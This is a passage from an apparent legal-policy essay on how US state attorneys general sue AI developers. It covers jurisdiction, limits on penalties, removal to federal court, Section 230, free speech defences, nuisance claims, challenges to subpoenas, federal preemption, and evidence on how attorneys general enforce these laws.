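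Downloadable models raise a different problem. Suppose a developer publishes its model's weights, the numbers a computer needs to run it, for anyone to copy for free. A man in Ohio downloads them, removes the safeguards and uses the model to harass his neighbours. The developer has no account for him, earned nothing from him and may not know he lives in Ohio.

The closest comparison may be *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), in which an English company's metal-cutting machine had badly injured a New Jersey worker's hand. The company had sold its machines through an independent American distributor, and no more than four had reached New Jersey. The Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts could not hear the case. An AI developer would be easier to sue in Ohio if thousands of businesses there had downloaded its model and it offered them paid support.

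If the AG cannot sue the developer, a local deployer may still be liable. A company in Ohio that builds the model into a product for Ohio teenagers has no jurisdictional defence. An American developer can also be sued in its home state, but only if the AG there brings the case.

### Counting only the harm in the state

In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court said Alabama could not punish BMW for sales that were lawful where they took place and did not affect Alabama's residents. An Alabama doctor had discovered that BMW repainted his new car before selling it and did not tell him. The jury awarded him $4,000 in compensation and $4 million in punitive damages, apparently by multiplying his loss by the roughly 1,000 repainted cars BMW had sold across the country, only 14 of them in Alabama. Alabama's supreme court halved the punitive award, but the U.S. Supreme Court found even $2 million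 grossly excessive.

In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), a Utah jury heard evidence about an insurer's practices across the country and awarded $145 million in punitive damages to a couple whose compensation came to $1 million. The Supreme Court rejected that award too. The justices said that conduct in other states can help show that a company acted deliberately, but only if it is connected to the harm the plaintiff suffered.

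Both rulings concerned private lawsuits, but a company would make the same argument against an AG who counted users in other states when calculating civil penalties. Florida could use a decision made in San Francisco as evidence that OpenAI knew about a danger, but it could count only violations connected with Florida. If a developer made the same false claim to 1 million Americans, 10,000 of them in Nebraska, and a court set the penalty at $2,000 for each person deceived, Nebraska could win $20 million. Penalties across the country would reach $2 billion only if every state sued and won at the same rate.

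### Why a settlement reaches further

A company can agree to terms that a court might have no power to impose. Merrill Lynch had one research department serving the whole country, so when it promised New York that its bankers would stop influencing analysts' pay, investors in every state benefited. An AI developer may also agree to terms that reach beyond one state, because changing how it trains a model changes the product for everyone. The developer can more easily confine an age check or a daily time limit to one state, since it can switch those on account by account.

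Florida is now seeking an order that combines terms of both kinds. On 28 September 2026 its AG, James Uthmeier, asked a state court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, lists the requests, which include:

- keeping minors in Florida off ChatGPT;
- stopping the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep people engaged;
- forbidding OpenAI to develop new models without independent safety guardrails.

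A Florida court could fairly easily justify the ban on minors, since it covers people in Florida, but the limit on new models would control research in California on products for the whole world. *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports Uthmeier's claim that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology. He also argues that the company's leaders have publicly asked governments for such limits. That helps him politically, but publicly supporting regulation is not the same as consenting to an order from a Florida judge. Consent would remove most of the difficulty over territory. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion by early December.

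### What the commerce clause still forbids

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between the states. Courts have long held that this clause also limits what states can do, even where Congress has passed no law. Most importantly, a state cannot favour its own businesses over outsiders.

Companies used to argue for a much broader limit, under which a state law was almost always invalid if its practical effect was to control business elsewhere. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork and produce very little of it, so nearly all the cost of the ban fell on farms in other states. The Court also voted 5 to 4 against letting the farmers' case continue on the narrower ground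 that the ban burdened trade too heavily.

By the same reasoning, a state can set conditions for chatbots offered to its residents, even if a developer in San Francisco has to redesign its product to meet them. But it cannot regulate a sale between two outsiders. *Federal judge halts Minnesota AG Ellison*, from the conservative think tank American Experiment, describes a Minnesota law against excessive price increases on generic drugs. The law covered drugs that reached consumers in the state, even if the manufacturer had sold them to a wholesaler elsewhere. Judge Patrick Schiltz blocked it because it regulated transactions wholly outside Minnesota. An AG would face the same objection if they sought an order to stop a California developer from licensing its model to a company in Nevada.

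### Why the cases stay in state court

A company facing many similar suits often prefers federal court, where a panel of judges can send them all to one judge for the stages before trial. No court has that power over cases in different states' courts. The company can move a case from state to federal court (called removal) only if the case could have started there. The usual grounds for removal are mostly unavailable when an AG sues.

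Federal courts can hear large disputes between citizens of different states. A state is not a citizen of any state, so a suit in the state's own name does not qualify as such a dispute.

The Class Action Fairness Act of 2005 lets companies move large class actions from state to federal court, along with "mass actions" that combine the money claims of 100 or more people. Makers of LCD screens tried to use the law when Mississippi's attorney general sued them over price-fixing, arguing that the real plaintiffs were the many Mississippians who had bought the screens. In *Mississippi v. AU Optronics* (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the suit was not a mass action because the state was the only plaintiff, even though it sought restitution for its residents.

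**A question of federal law.** OpenAI moved Florida's lawsuit to federal court because the state's complaint mentions the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Uthmeier had prepared for this by disclaiming any federal claim in his complaint and stating that it cites federal laws only as standards that help to show what is unfair or deceptive under Florida law.

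Judge Cannon sent the case back to state court in September. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that she found no federal jurisdiction over state consumer claims that rest on a breach of federal law. She also rejected complete preemption, a rare doctrine that treats a state claim as federal when a federal law displaces state law thoroughly enough. Other judges don't have to follow her, but AGs elsewhere can copy the disclaimer. Even an unsuccessful removal helps a company a little by delaying the case, and this one took up most of the summer. An AG who wants to enforce the children's privacy act directly has to sue in federal court, as the states in the main Meta case did.

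OpenAI has argued in private litigation that duplicate cases are costly. Bernard and Hendrix note that California's courts have combined many of the private suits over ChatGPT into a single proceeding. Mealey's *OpenAI Says State Action Should Take Lead In ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Case* (2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss or pause a separate suit about a murder-suicide because it overlapped with that proceeding. The same request would be much less persuasive in Kansas, where the AG would reply that no other state's court can collect Kansas penalties.

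### One state's deal does not bind another

An AG can give up only their own state's claims. States must generally respect each other's court judgments, but a judgment cannot take away the rights of people who had no part in the case. In *Baker v. General Motors* (1998), GM had settled with a former engineer in Michigan, and the court there had ordered him not to testify against the company. A Missouri family suing GM over a fatal car fire then called him as a witness, and the Supreme Court held that the Michigan order could not stop him from testifying there. Similarly, an AI developer's confidential settlement in one state might not stop its former staff from testifying if another AG subpoenaed them.

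### When two states want opposite things

Most differences between states' rules are in how strict they are. If one state limits teenagers to two hours a day on a chatbot and another to one hour, the developer can obey both by limiting all teenagers to one hour. Contradictory rules are less common, but they could easily arise over teenagers' privacy.

Suppose a company offers the same chatbot to teenagers across the country. A court in State A orders it to alert a parent whenever a user under 18 talks about suicide. State B's attorney general, worried about teenagers with abusive parents, wins an order forbidding the company from sharing anything a teenager says without the teenager's consent. This example is hypothetical, but Florida has already complained that OpenAI alerts parents too rarely.

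| Whom the orders cover | Can the company obey both? |
|---|---|
| Each order covers only teenagers who live in that state | Yes, with two versions of the product |
| State A's order covers the whole country, and State B's covers its own residents | Not for teenagers in State B |
| Both orders cover the whole country | Not for any teenager who refuses consent |

AI companies can practically offer a separate version of a tool in one state. Minnesota banned AI tools that make fake nude images of identifiable people from 1 August 2026, and xAI sued to block the law. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that xAI's chatbot had changed within the state before a judge refused on 4 September to suspend the law. The state's lawyers had argued in their *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion* (2026) that any financial harm to xAI was minor because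 it could adjust its tool. The judge also criticised xAI for waiting to sue, writing that it would have acted sooner if it "genuinely feared irreparable harm", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

Splitting the product by state still leaves awkward cases, such as a child whose family lives in State A but who attends boarding school in State B, or a child with one parent in each. The company would need to know where its users live, which means collecting more data about children. Defining "resident" the same way in both orders would also help.

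If State A's order covered the whole country, the company could ask the court to narrow it to State A's residents, relying on the limits in *BMW v. Gore* and *State Farm*. Its position would be weaker if it had agreed to the nationwide term in a settlement, though it could still ask the AG or the judge to change the term. JURIST reports that the courts that entered the Meta settlement have the power to modify it. A careful company would avoid the problem by insisting on a clause that lets it follow another state's law for that state's residents. It could also negotiate one set of terms with all the states, or ask Congress for a national rule.

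The Supreme Court has occasionally settled such a conflict by striking down one state's rule. In the 1950s Illinois required trucks to have curved mudguards, while Arkansas required straight ones. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959) the court found that the Illinois rule placed too heavy a burden on trade between states, partly because changing a truck's mudguards took two to four hours. A chatbot maker would struggle to win on that ground, since it can apply different settings to users in different states without any such delay.

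## Can AI companies defeat these cases in court or in Congress?

AI companies have few good defences against an AG when they have made false claims in their own advertising. They have better ones when the case concerns what a chatbot wrote or what a user did afterwards, and they can sometimes challenge a subpoena before answering it. None of these defences would end all the cases. Congress could end nearly all of them by displacing state law, but it has not passed any of the proposals to do so.

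### Section 230 and text written by a chatbot

Section 230, part of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of what other people post there. If someone defames a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the author but not Meta. AGs have no general exemption, because states can enforce their own laws only where those laws are consistent with Section 230. Under the test in the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), a company has to show that:

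- it runs an interactive computer service, such as a website or app;
- the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information;
- somebody else provided that information.

A chatbot developer will struggle to meet the last condition. The statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as its provider, and the developer's model composes the reply. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT only rearranges other people's words at a user's request, much like a search engine, but a search engine shows text that somebody else wrote. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's chatbot invented a criminal record for him and sources for it.

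Google did not rely on Section 230 when it asked a Delaware court to dismiss Starbuck's defamation suit. It argued that he had not shown that the statements harmed him, reached anyone else, or were made with "actual malice", meaning that Google knew they were false or recklessly ignored that possibility. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) rejected all three arguments in July but took no position on how defamation law should treat AI. Character Technologies did not raise Section 230 either when a bereaved mother sued it. An expert told Fortune (2025) that the company was in effect recognising that the defence probably doesn't work for chatbots.

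Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested much the same at a 2023 hearing, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*. That year Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to explicitly exclude generative AI from Section 230. A company could argue that the bill would not have been needed if the law already excluded AI, but courts give little weight to bills that never passed.

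Cases are harder when a person and a model both contributed to the text. Federal judges in northern California have ruled that a website keeps its protection when it uses AI to moderate posts but may lose it when its AI tools alter advertisements, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the judge in *Bouck v. Meta*, one of the advertising cases, had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and that other courts need not follow the ruling.

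Character.AI raises a similar problem because users write many of its characters. If a user wrote the description of Emilie, the false psychiatrist in Pennsylvania's case, Character Technologies could blame that user for the claim to be a doctor, but less easily for the invalid licence number, which the chatbot supplied in conversation.

### Suing over design

An AG can also try to avoid Section 230 by suing over how a product works. Massachusetts alleged that Meta used features such as infinite scroll and constant notifications to keep children on Instagram, and that it lied about the app's safety. Meta answered that deciding how and when to show posts is part of a publisher's job. On 10 April 2026 the state's highest court ruled against Meta, holding that Section 230 covers claims that blame a company for the content of other people's posts, whereas Massachusetts was suing over Meta's own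 design and statements.

Mass Law Blog describes this as the first time a state high court had considered the question on a full appeal and ruled unanimously against the platform. In February a Kentucky judge had rejected the same defence in the state's suit against TikTok. Net Influencer quotes the judge's finding that the state's theory "does not depend upon the contents of any particular video or post".

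In *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* (Technology & Marketing Law Blog, 2026), law professor Eric Goldman objects that the Massachusetts ruling severely limits, and perhaps eliminates, Section 230 in that state. He has a point about social media, since infinite scroll would do little harm if the posts were dull. The objection matters less for chatbots, because the developer's own model writes most of what the user reads.

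Even an unsuccessful Section 230 defence can delay a case. The Massachusetts court held that the law protects a company from having to defend a case, as well as from paying damages, so Meta could appeal before trial. Massachusetts sued in October 2023, and two and a half years later it was still arguing about whether the case could proceed. A federal appeals court in Denver has read the law differently, so companies cannot count on an early appeal everywhere.

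The defence is most useful to businesses that carry other people's scams. In September 2026 a federal judge dismissed a suit accusing Google of advertising its app store as safe while it offered fake cryptocurrency apps, though the plaintiffs may revise their claims and try again (Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*). The plaintiffs had challenged Google's own statements, an approach that succeeded for Massachusetts against Meta, so courts disagree even on that approach.

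An AG pursuing a platform over scams would therefore want evidence that the platform helped create them. In *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, Goldman describes a case against EZ Lynk, whose app store included software for evading vehicle emission controls. In 2025 a federal appeals court denied the company Section 230 protection because it had allegedly worked with the software's makers. A social media company whose AI tools rewrote a scammer's advertisement might lose protection in the same way.

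### Is chatbot output protected speech?

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself following conversations with one of its chatbots. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims, as it has often barred suits blaming other media for a death. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, in a Florida federal court, allowed most of the case to continue. She said the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot) are speech (Brittain 2025, Reuters).

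The ruling was narrower than many headlines suggested. Conway said she was not prepared to treat the output as speech "at this stage", according to AP's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*, and she accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive information. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, calls her analysis "cursory" in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

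The ruling is most useful to AGs because it also let Garcia's claim under Florida's UDAP statute proceed (Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025)). Florida's AG is now suing OpenAI under the same statute.

Conway's doubts about whether a model's words are speech may not last. People use chatbots to get information and opinions, and a court could protect their right to receive them without deciding whether a model can speak. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, because children have free speech rights too. Florida has asked a court to keep minors off ChatGPT, and OpenAI could object on the same ground. OpenAI would have a weaker objection to an order requiring age checks or reminders to take a break.

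False advertising is not protected speech, even if chatbot output is. Kentucky could therefore still sue over Character Technologies' promises to parents, although the company may say that calling safety a "top priority" is too vague to be false. A state has a stronger case against an advertised error rate, like the one Texas challenged at Pieces Technologies, because it can check the figure.

Social media companies have also argued that design choices are speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choice of which posts to show as a form of expression. The Kentucky judge decided that the case against TikTok was different and rejected the company's First Amendment defence, according to State AG Report's *TikTok Can't Scroll Past Kentucky's Lawsuit*.

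OpenAI is using the free speech defence in a private suit over the shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow of one of the victims asked the court to reject that defence in October 2026. The judge does not appear to have ruled.

### Public nuisance and causation

California and Florida both accuse OpenAI of creating a public nuisance. States and cities brought the same claim against companies that made and sold opioid painkillers, with mixed results.

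In 2019 an Oklahoma judge ordered the drug maker Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million to help the state deal with its opioid epidemic. The Oklahoma Supreme Court reversed the decision in 2021, holding that the state could not use nuisance law against a company for making, marketing and selling a lawful product. It noted that the company had no control over its pills after selling them, and worried that a manufacturer could remain liable forever. In December 2024 Ohio's supreme court ruled that the state's product liability statute had abolished such claims, which removed the basis for a $650 million award against CVS, Walgreens and Walmart.

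These rulings did not prevent a settlement. In July 2021 Johnson & Johnson and three drug distributors agreed to pay up to $26 billion to states and local governments. Nuisance claims gave the states bargaining power while their legal basis was uncertain, and an AI developer may also decide to settle before the higher courts rule.

Unlike a drug maker, OpenAI cannot say that it lost control of its product when it sold it, because it runs ChatGPT on its own systems and can change how the chatbot replies at any time. A developer that publishes its model's weights could make that argument much more convincingly.

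California's case over the Hugging Face attack also looks more like a traditional nuisance claim than the opioid cases did. The harm came from OpenAI's own experiments, like chemicals leaking from a factory onto its neighbours' land, rather than from customers misusing a product. California's courts have been more receptive to nuisance claims than Oklahoma's. In the lead paint case, an appeals court upheld liability in 2017 because the companies had promoted their paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. The state will still have to persuade a court that breaking into private computer systems harmed a right shared by the public.

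Florida's nuisance claim has the opposite problem, because it concerns a product on general sale. OpenAI can also argue that the state has not shown ChatGPT caused the worst harms. In the private litigation over the university shooting, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Florida's deception claims could survive even if a court accepts that argument.

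### Challenging the subpoena

A company can always ask a state judge to narrow or cancel an attorney general's subpoena. Many would rather ask a federal judge, who is outside the state's court system, but federal judges used to turn most of them away.

*Google v. Hood* (2016) shows why it can be hard to block a state attorney general's subpoena in federal court. Jim Hood, Mississippi's attorney general, sent Google a 79-page subpoena about illegal drugs, pirated films and other unlawful material accessible through its services. Google persuaded a federal judge to block it, but an appeals court lifted the block. The appeals court reasoned that Hood could not enforce the subpoena without going to a state court, where Google could raise the same objections, and that until then Google had suffered no injury that required a federal court's help.

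Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, did better in a case with a political element. In November 2023 it reported that X, Elon Musk's social network, was showing large companies' ads beside pro-Nazi posts. Ken Paxton, the Texas AG, opened an investigation under the state's UDAP statute and demanded the group's internal documents. In May 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld an order blocking the demand, finding that Paxton had probably retaliated against the group for its reporting.

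The Supreme Court then gave some recipients a clearer route to federal court. Matthew Platkin, then New Jersey's AG, had demanded the names of donors to First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a religious nonprofit that counsels pregnant women against abortion. On 29 April 2026 the justices ruled unanimously that First Choice could sue in federal court even though no state court had ordered it to comply. Jenner & Block's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* explains that the demand itself could deter donors, which burdened the group's freedom of association. The justices did not decide whether the demand was lawful.

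The American Civil Liberties Union supports abortion rights but backed First Choice on the free speech question, according to WHYY's *Supreme Court sides with N.J. anti-abortion center raising 1st Amendment fears*. King & Spalding's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) calls the ruling a "potentially powerful tool" for anyone who receives such a demand.

It will probably help AI developers less than nonprofits. A developer would struggle to explain how a request for safety test results stops anyone from speaking or joining a group. It would have a better case if an AG asked for users' names or conversations, or if the AG disliked a chatbot's politics. Missouri's 2025 demand about a chatbot that had ranked President Trump poorly comes closest to the Media Matters case.

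A developer that wants a federal judge to hear its challenge also has to move quickly, because federal judges usually stay out once a state has started its own enforcement case. In March 2026 a federal judge dismissed Snap's attempt to stop Utah from applying its consumer protection laws to the way Snapchat treats children, because a ruling might have interfered with the state's own lawsuit (Bloomberg Law's *Utah Wins Dismissal of Snapchat Suit Over Age-Check Enforcement* (2026)). An AG with enough evidence can therefore weaken this defence by suing first.

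### xAI's challenge to a state AI law

AI companies can also challenge the laws that AGs enforce. Since 1 January 2026 California has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. xAI sued three days before the law took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

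xAI relies on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. Broadly, it objects that the state is forcing it to speak, taking its trade secrets without payment and leaving it to guess what the law requires. Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March to suspend the law while the case continued. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes his view that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning. That was not enough, because a company normally has to show that it is likely to win. Bernal criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

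xAI has appealed. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which often defends free speech against governments, supports California on the First Amendment claim. It argues in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* that governments should have wide freedom to require accurate information about commercial products.

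If xAI won, California would lose a law that makes an AG's job easier, since checking whether a company published a summary is simpler than proving that its silence deceived consumers. But the state could still use its general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Companies are much less likely to overturn that whole ban, because it covers every kind of business and has existed for decades.

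### How New York won the right to sue national banks

Preemption may be the most powerful defence, because a federal law can displace an otherwise valid state law. New York's attorneys general fought the banking industry over it.

Federal law gives the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency sole power to supervise national banks. In 2005 Eliot Spitzer asked several of them for unpublished lending records, because public data suggested that black and Hispanic borrowers were paying more for mortgages. The federal regulator and the Clearing House Association, a group of large banks, sued to stop him, and the lower courts sided with them. Andrew Cuomo took over the case when he became attorney general.

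In *Cuomo v. Clearing House* (2009), the Supreme Court held 5 to 4 that supervising a bank is different from enforcing the law against it. New York could sue a national bank for breaking the state's fair-lending law, even though it had no power to supervise the bank. But the AG could not subpoena the bank on his own authority. He had to sue first and then request documents like any other litigant.

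The ruling therefore let New York sue national banks but not demand their files first, which Spitzer had done with Merrill Lynch. Congress wrote the ruling into the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010. If Congress gave a federal agency sole power to supervise AI developers, a court might apply the same limit. AGs could still sue over deception, but might have to sue before seeing internal test results.

### Did Congress preempt the Martin Act?

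Defendants have also argued that federal securities laws override the Martin Act. McTamaney (2016) defends this position in *NY High Court Ignores Preemption Defense to Martin Act*, an article for the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group. In 1995 Congress made private securities fraud suits harder to bring, and in 1998 it stopped investors from avoiding the new limits through large class actions under state law. McTamaney argues that a state cannot use the Martin Act, which requires no proof of intent or reliance, to recover money for the same investors.

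Spitzer's case against Maurice Greenberg, the former head of the insurer AIG, tested the preemption argument. One appeals judge accepted it in a 2012 dissent. Cuomo's office, and later Eric Schneiderman's, defended the case, and the state eventually dropped its claim for damages. In 2016 the Court of Appeals allowed the state to keep seeking an injunction and the return of bonuses. It rejected the preemption argument in half a sentence, which McTamaney reasonably criticises as inadequate for such an important question.

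The state still has the better argument. The 1995 and 1998 federal laws deal mainly with private lawsuits, and the 1998 law expressly preserves the power of state securities regulators to investigate and bring enforcement actions. A 1996 law removed much of the states' role in approving securities but left them free to pursue fraud. If Congress passed an AI law, similar provisions, called savings clauses, would largely determine whether AGs could continue their cases.

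### Federal attempts to block state AI laws

Since 2025 the federal government has tried several ways to limit state AI regulation. Most have focused on AI-specific laws, but some pose a greater threat to general UDAP statutes than others.

| Attempt | Status | Would a general UDAP statute survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, May 2025 | The Senate removed it in July 2025 | Probably, but companies could have disputed some uses |
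| FCC inquiry, September 2025 | An inquiry, which has no effect on state law by itself | Almost certainly |
| Clause proposed for the annual defence bill, November 2025 | Congress left it out | Uncertain, as it would have depended on the final wording |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Signed by President Trump | Yes, since the order cannot repeal a state law |
| House draft, June 2026 | Not passed | Probably for false advertising, less clearly for cases about training and testing |
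| Senate draft, September 2026 | Not passed | Uncertain, and dependent on how it defines a state AI law |

The 2025 ban, which began in a House budget bill, would have stopped states from enforcing laws that regulate AI, except general laws that treat AI like comparable technology. A later Senate compromise would have protected certain laws, including those on unfair or deceptive practices, as long as they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A company accused of deception could have spent years arguing about that phrase. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

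The FCC asked whether state AI laws were preventing companies from providing telecommunications services. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025), from the California Attorney General's office, reports that Bonta and 23 other attorneys general replied that the FCC had no authority over information services such as AI. The statute the FCC cited also lets states protect consumers' rights, provided they treat competitors equally. A case about a dishonest chatbot advertisement would fall well outside what the FCC could block.

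Bonta also joined a group of 36 AGs opposing the clause in the defence bill. They wanted to keep their power both to apply existing laws to AI and to enforce new ones.

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI. He argued that heavy regulation could hold the industry back in its competition with China, according to Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*. The order told officials to list state laws for the federal government to challenge and threatened some states' broadband funding. It directed the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states.

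An executive order cannot displace a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. The task force would be unlikely to target a UDAP statute that also covers car dealers and gyms, but the order could affect particular uses of one. The order asked the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state requirements to alter an AI model's truthful output. A lender in Earnest's position might argue that correcting its model for disparate impact amounted to such an alteration, though a court would not have to accept the FTC's view.

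The bills of 2026 are a greater risk, since Congress can displace state law directly. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours and that unions and consumer groups also opposed it. In September *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a separate Senate draft that would override state AI laws and impose new federal duties on developers.

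The current cases against OpenAI could fare differently depending on how closely they concern "development". The eight states that sued in October could argue that most of their claims concern what the company told consumers about ChatGPT. California's complaint that OpenAI tested its models without proper safeguards is much closer to regulating development, even though the state relies on a general law. Florida's request for limits on new models would be even more vulnerable. A company could also argue that an attorney general who demands a different training method is regulating AI through a lawsuit.

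A well-drafted savings clause could prevent most of these arguments by preserving AGs' power to enforce general consumer protection laws against AI companies. It would also need to preserve their power to demand documents before suing. Without that, AGs could end up like New York after the *Cuomo* ruling, able to sue a company but unable to demand its internal records first.

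## Should prosecutors be writing these rules?

Congress may soon decide whether AGs keep these powers over AI companies, so it matters how well they use them. Critics argue that settlements make policy without a vote, that companies sign them out of fear, and that politically ambitious lawyers are poor judges of product design. Defenders reply that voters can remove a bad AG and that AGs act when federal agencies will not. For years, both sides had almost no data to support their arguments.

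### What AGs do with the power

For *Strategies of Public UDAP Enforcement* (2018), Cox, Widman and Totten collected every case that state and federal enforcers resolved in 2014 under a broad ban on unfair or deceptive practices. They sent public records requests to every state, and every state answered. Single states brought 671 of the 798 cases. For each case, they recorded 147 facts about the allegations and outcome from the legal documents, and they looked up the size of the companies in business databases.

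The typical state case was much smaller than the Merrill Lynch case. In just over half of cases, the state pursued only individuals, or a business with no more than six employees or less than $592,000 in annual revenue. Home repairs and car sales were the most common subjects. Only 7% involved a company with more than 400 employees or $166 million in revenue.

The states enforced very similar laws in very different ways. Cox and colleagues grouped them by seven enforcement strategies, with a few outliers, counting the District of Columbia as a state. The sums leave out cases in which the defendant never responded.

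| Strategy | States | Money won | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-enforcers | 9 | $0.1 million | Three small cases at most |
| Low-volume enforcers | 9 | $2.2 million | Two to five cases |
| Low-volume plus | 4 | $37.7 million | Two to ten cases, one of them worth over $1 million |
| Outsourcers | 5 | $53.2 million | A few cases against very large companies, often with private lawyers |
| Street cops | 6 | $1.2 million | Many cases against individuals and tiny businesses |
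| Street cops plus | 5 | $17.1 million | The same, with some larger companies |
| Heavies | 9 | $113.8 million | Many cases, including some against large companies |
| Outliers | 4 | $7.3 million | Nine to twelve cases, with no common pattern |

One year is a small sample for any single state, but states followed much the same strategies in 2018. The bigger limitation is that the study measured what enforcers won, not whether businesses behaved better afterwards. It also predates the AI cases, and states brought few data privacy cases in 2014, though those are probably the closest comparison.

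### Rules without a public hearing

Barkow judges prosecutors as regulators by their accountability, competence and procedural reliability. Procedure is the easiest of the three to criticise, because settlements don't go through public comment and often don't go through court review. Of the 293 written assurances in the 2014 data, only 80 showed evidence of being filed with a court.

Copland (2021) objects that such lawsuits let officials shape private business "without statutory authorization" and largely escape legislative oversight. Copland is at the Manhattan Institute, the think tank that helped fund Epstein's article. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Regulation by Prosecutor* (2018) makes a similar point about corporate crime, where prosecutors write an agreement with the company, monitor it and decide whether the company has kept to it.

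Copland's phrase is too strong for consumer cases, because legislatures deliberately chose a broad ban. His complaint is fairer when applied to settlement terms, which can go well beyond any statute. For example, no legislature voted for the two-hour limit that Meta accepted for teenagers on Instagram and Facebook.

Defenders say elections make up for this, since voters choose most AGs. But a nationwide change to a product also affects people who had no vote. If Tennessee persuaded a developer to retrain its model, users in Oregon could not vote out Tennessee's AG. Tennessee's own voters could not either, because the state supreme court appoints the AG. Where AGs are elected, voters judge them on everything the office does, and few will have read a settlement.

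Rival enforcers may be a better check. Cox and colleagues cite scholars who have studied how state and federal enforcers with overlapping authority can hold each other to account, including Margaret Lemos, a law professor who also criticises AGs. The SEC, for example, knew about Wall Street research analysts' conflicts of interest, but did much more about them after Spitzer embarrassed it.

A comment period would answer much of the objection. Since 1974 the US Justice Department has had to publish its proposed antitrust settlements and take comments, normally for 60 days, before a judge decides whether each settlement serves the public interest. The Meta settlement came almost five years after the investigation began, so another 60 days would have added little delay and given teenagers and rival companies a chance to object.

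### Do companies settle weak cases?

Spitzer's critics say he never had to prove his claims. The libertarian Cato Institute argues in a commentary on the Marsh settlement that he quoted insurers' letters out of context. It also points out that in one of his examples, involving a South Carolina school district, a losing insurer paid Marsh a contingent commission but the winner did not. Marsh settled, so no trial tested the case against the company. In 2008 a judge convicted two former Marsh executives over the alleged bid-rigging, but threw out the convictions in 2010. The commentary's claim that Spitzer damaged New York City's economy is weaker, because the unemployment rate it cites fell from 8.4% to 6.2% while he was still bringing cases.

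Epstein's broader worry is that methods that work against guilty companies also work against innocent ones, so a company that fears an accusation may abandon a useful, legal project. He would rather limit the New York AG's discretion through procedure than rewrite the fraud law. As an example of restraint, he cites the FTC, whose commissioners published a statement limiting their own use of a vague power.

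In the 2014 data, states and the FTC fought 32 cases to a decision and lost one, and no defendant won an appeal. That is somewhat reassuring, because AGs should have lost more often if they routinely brought weak cases. But most of the defendants were small, and a builder with five employees may lose because he cannot afford a good lawyer. New York has done worse against wealthy defendants. It lost to Exxon at trial, and an appeals court threw out its award against Donald Trump.

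Coercion is probably a smaller problem with OpenAI or Google than it was with Merrill, because an accusation does them less harm. A small AI company is more vulnerable. Pieces Technologies denied wrongdoing but still accepted a five-year agreement with Texas.

### Lawyers as product designers

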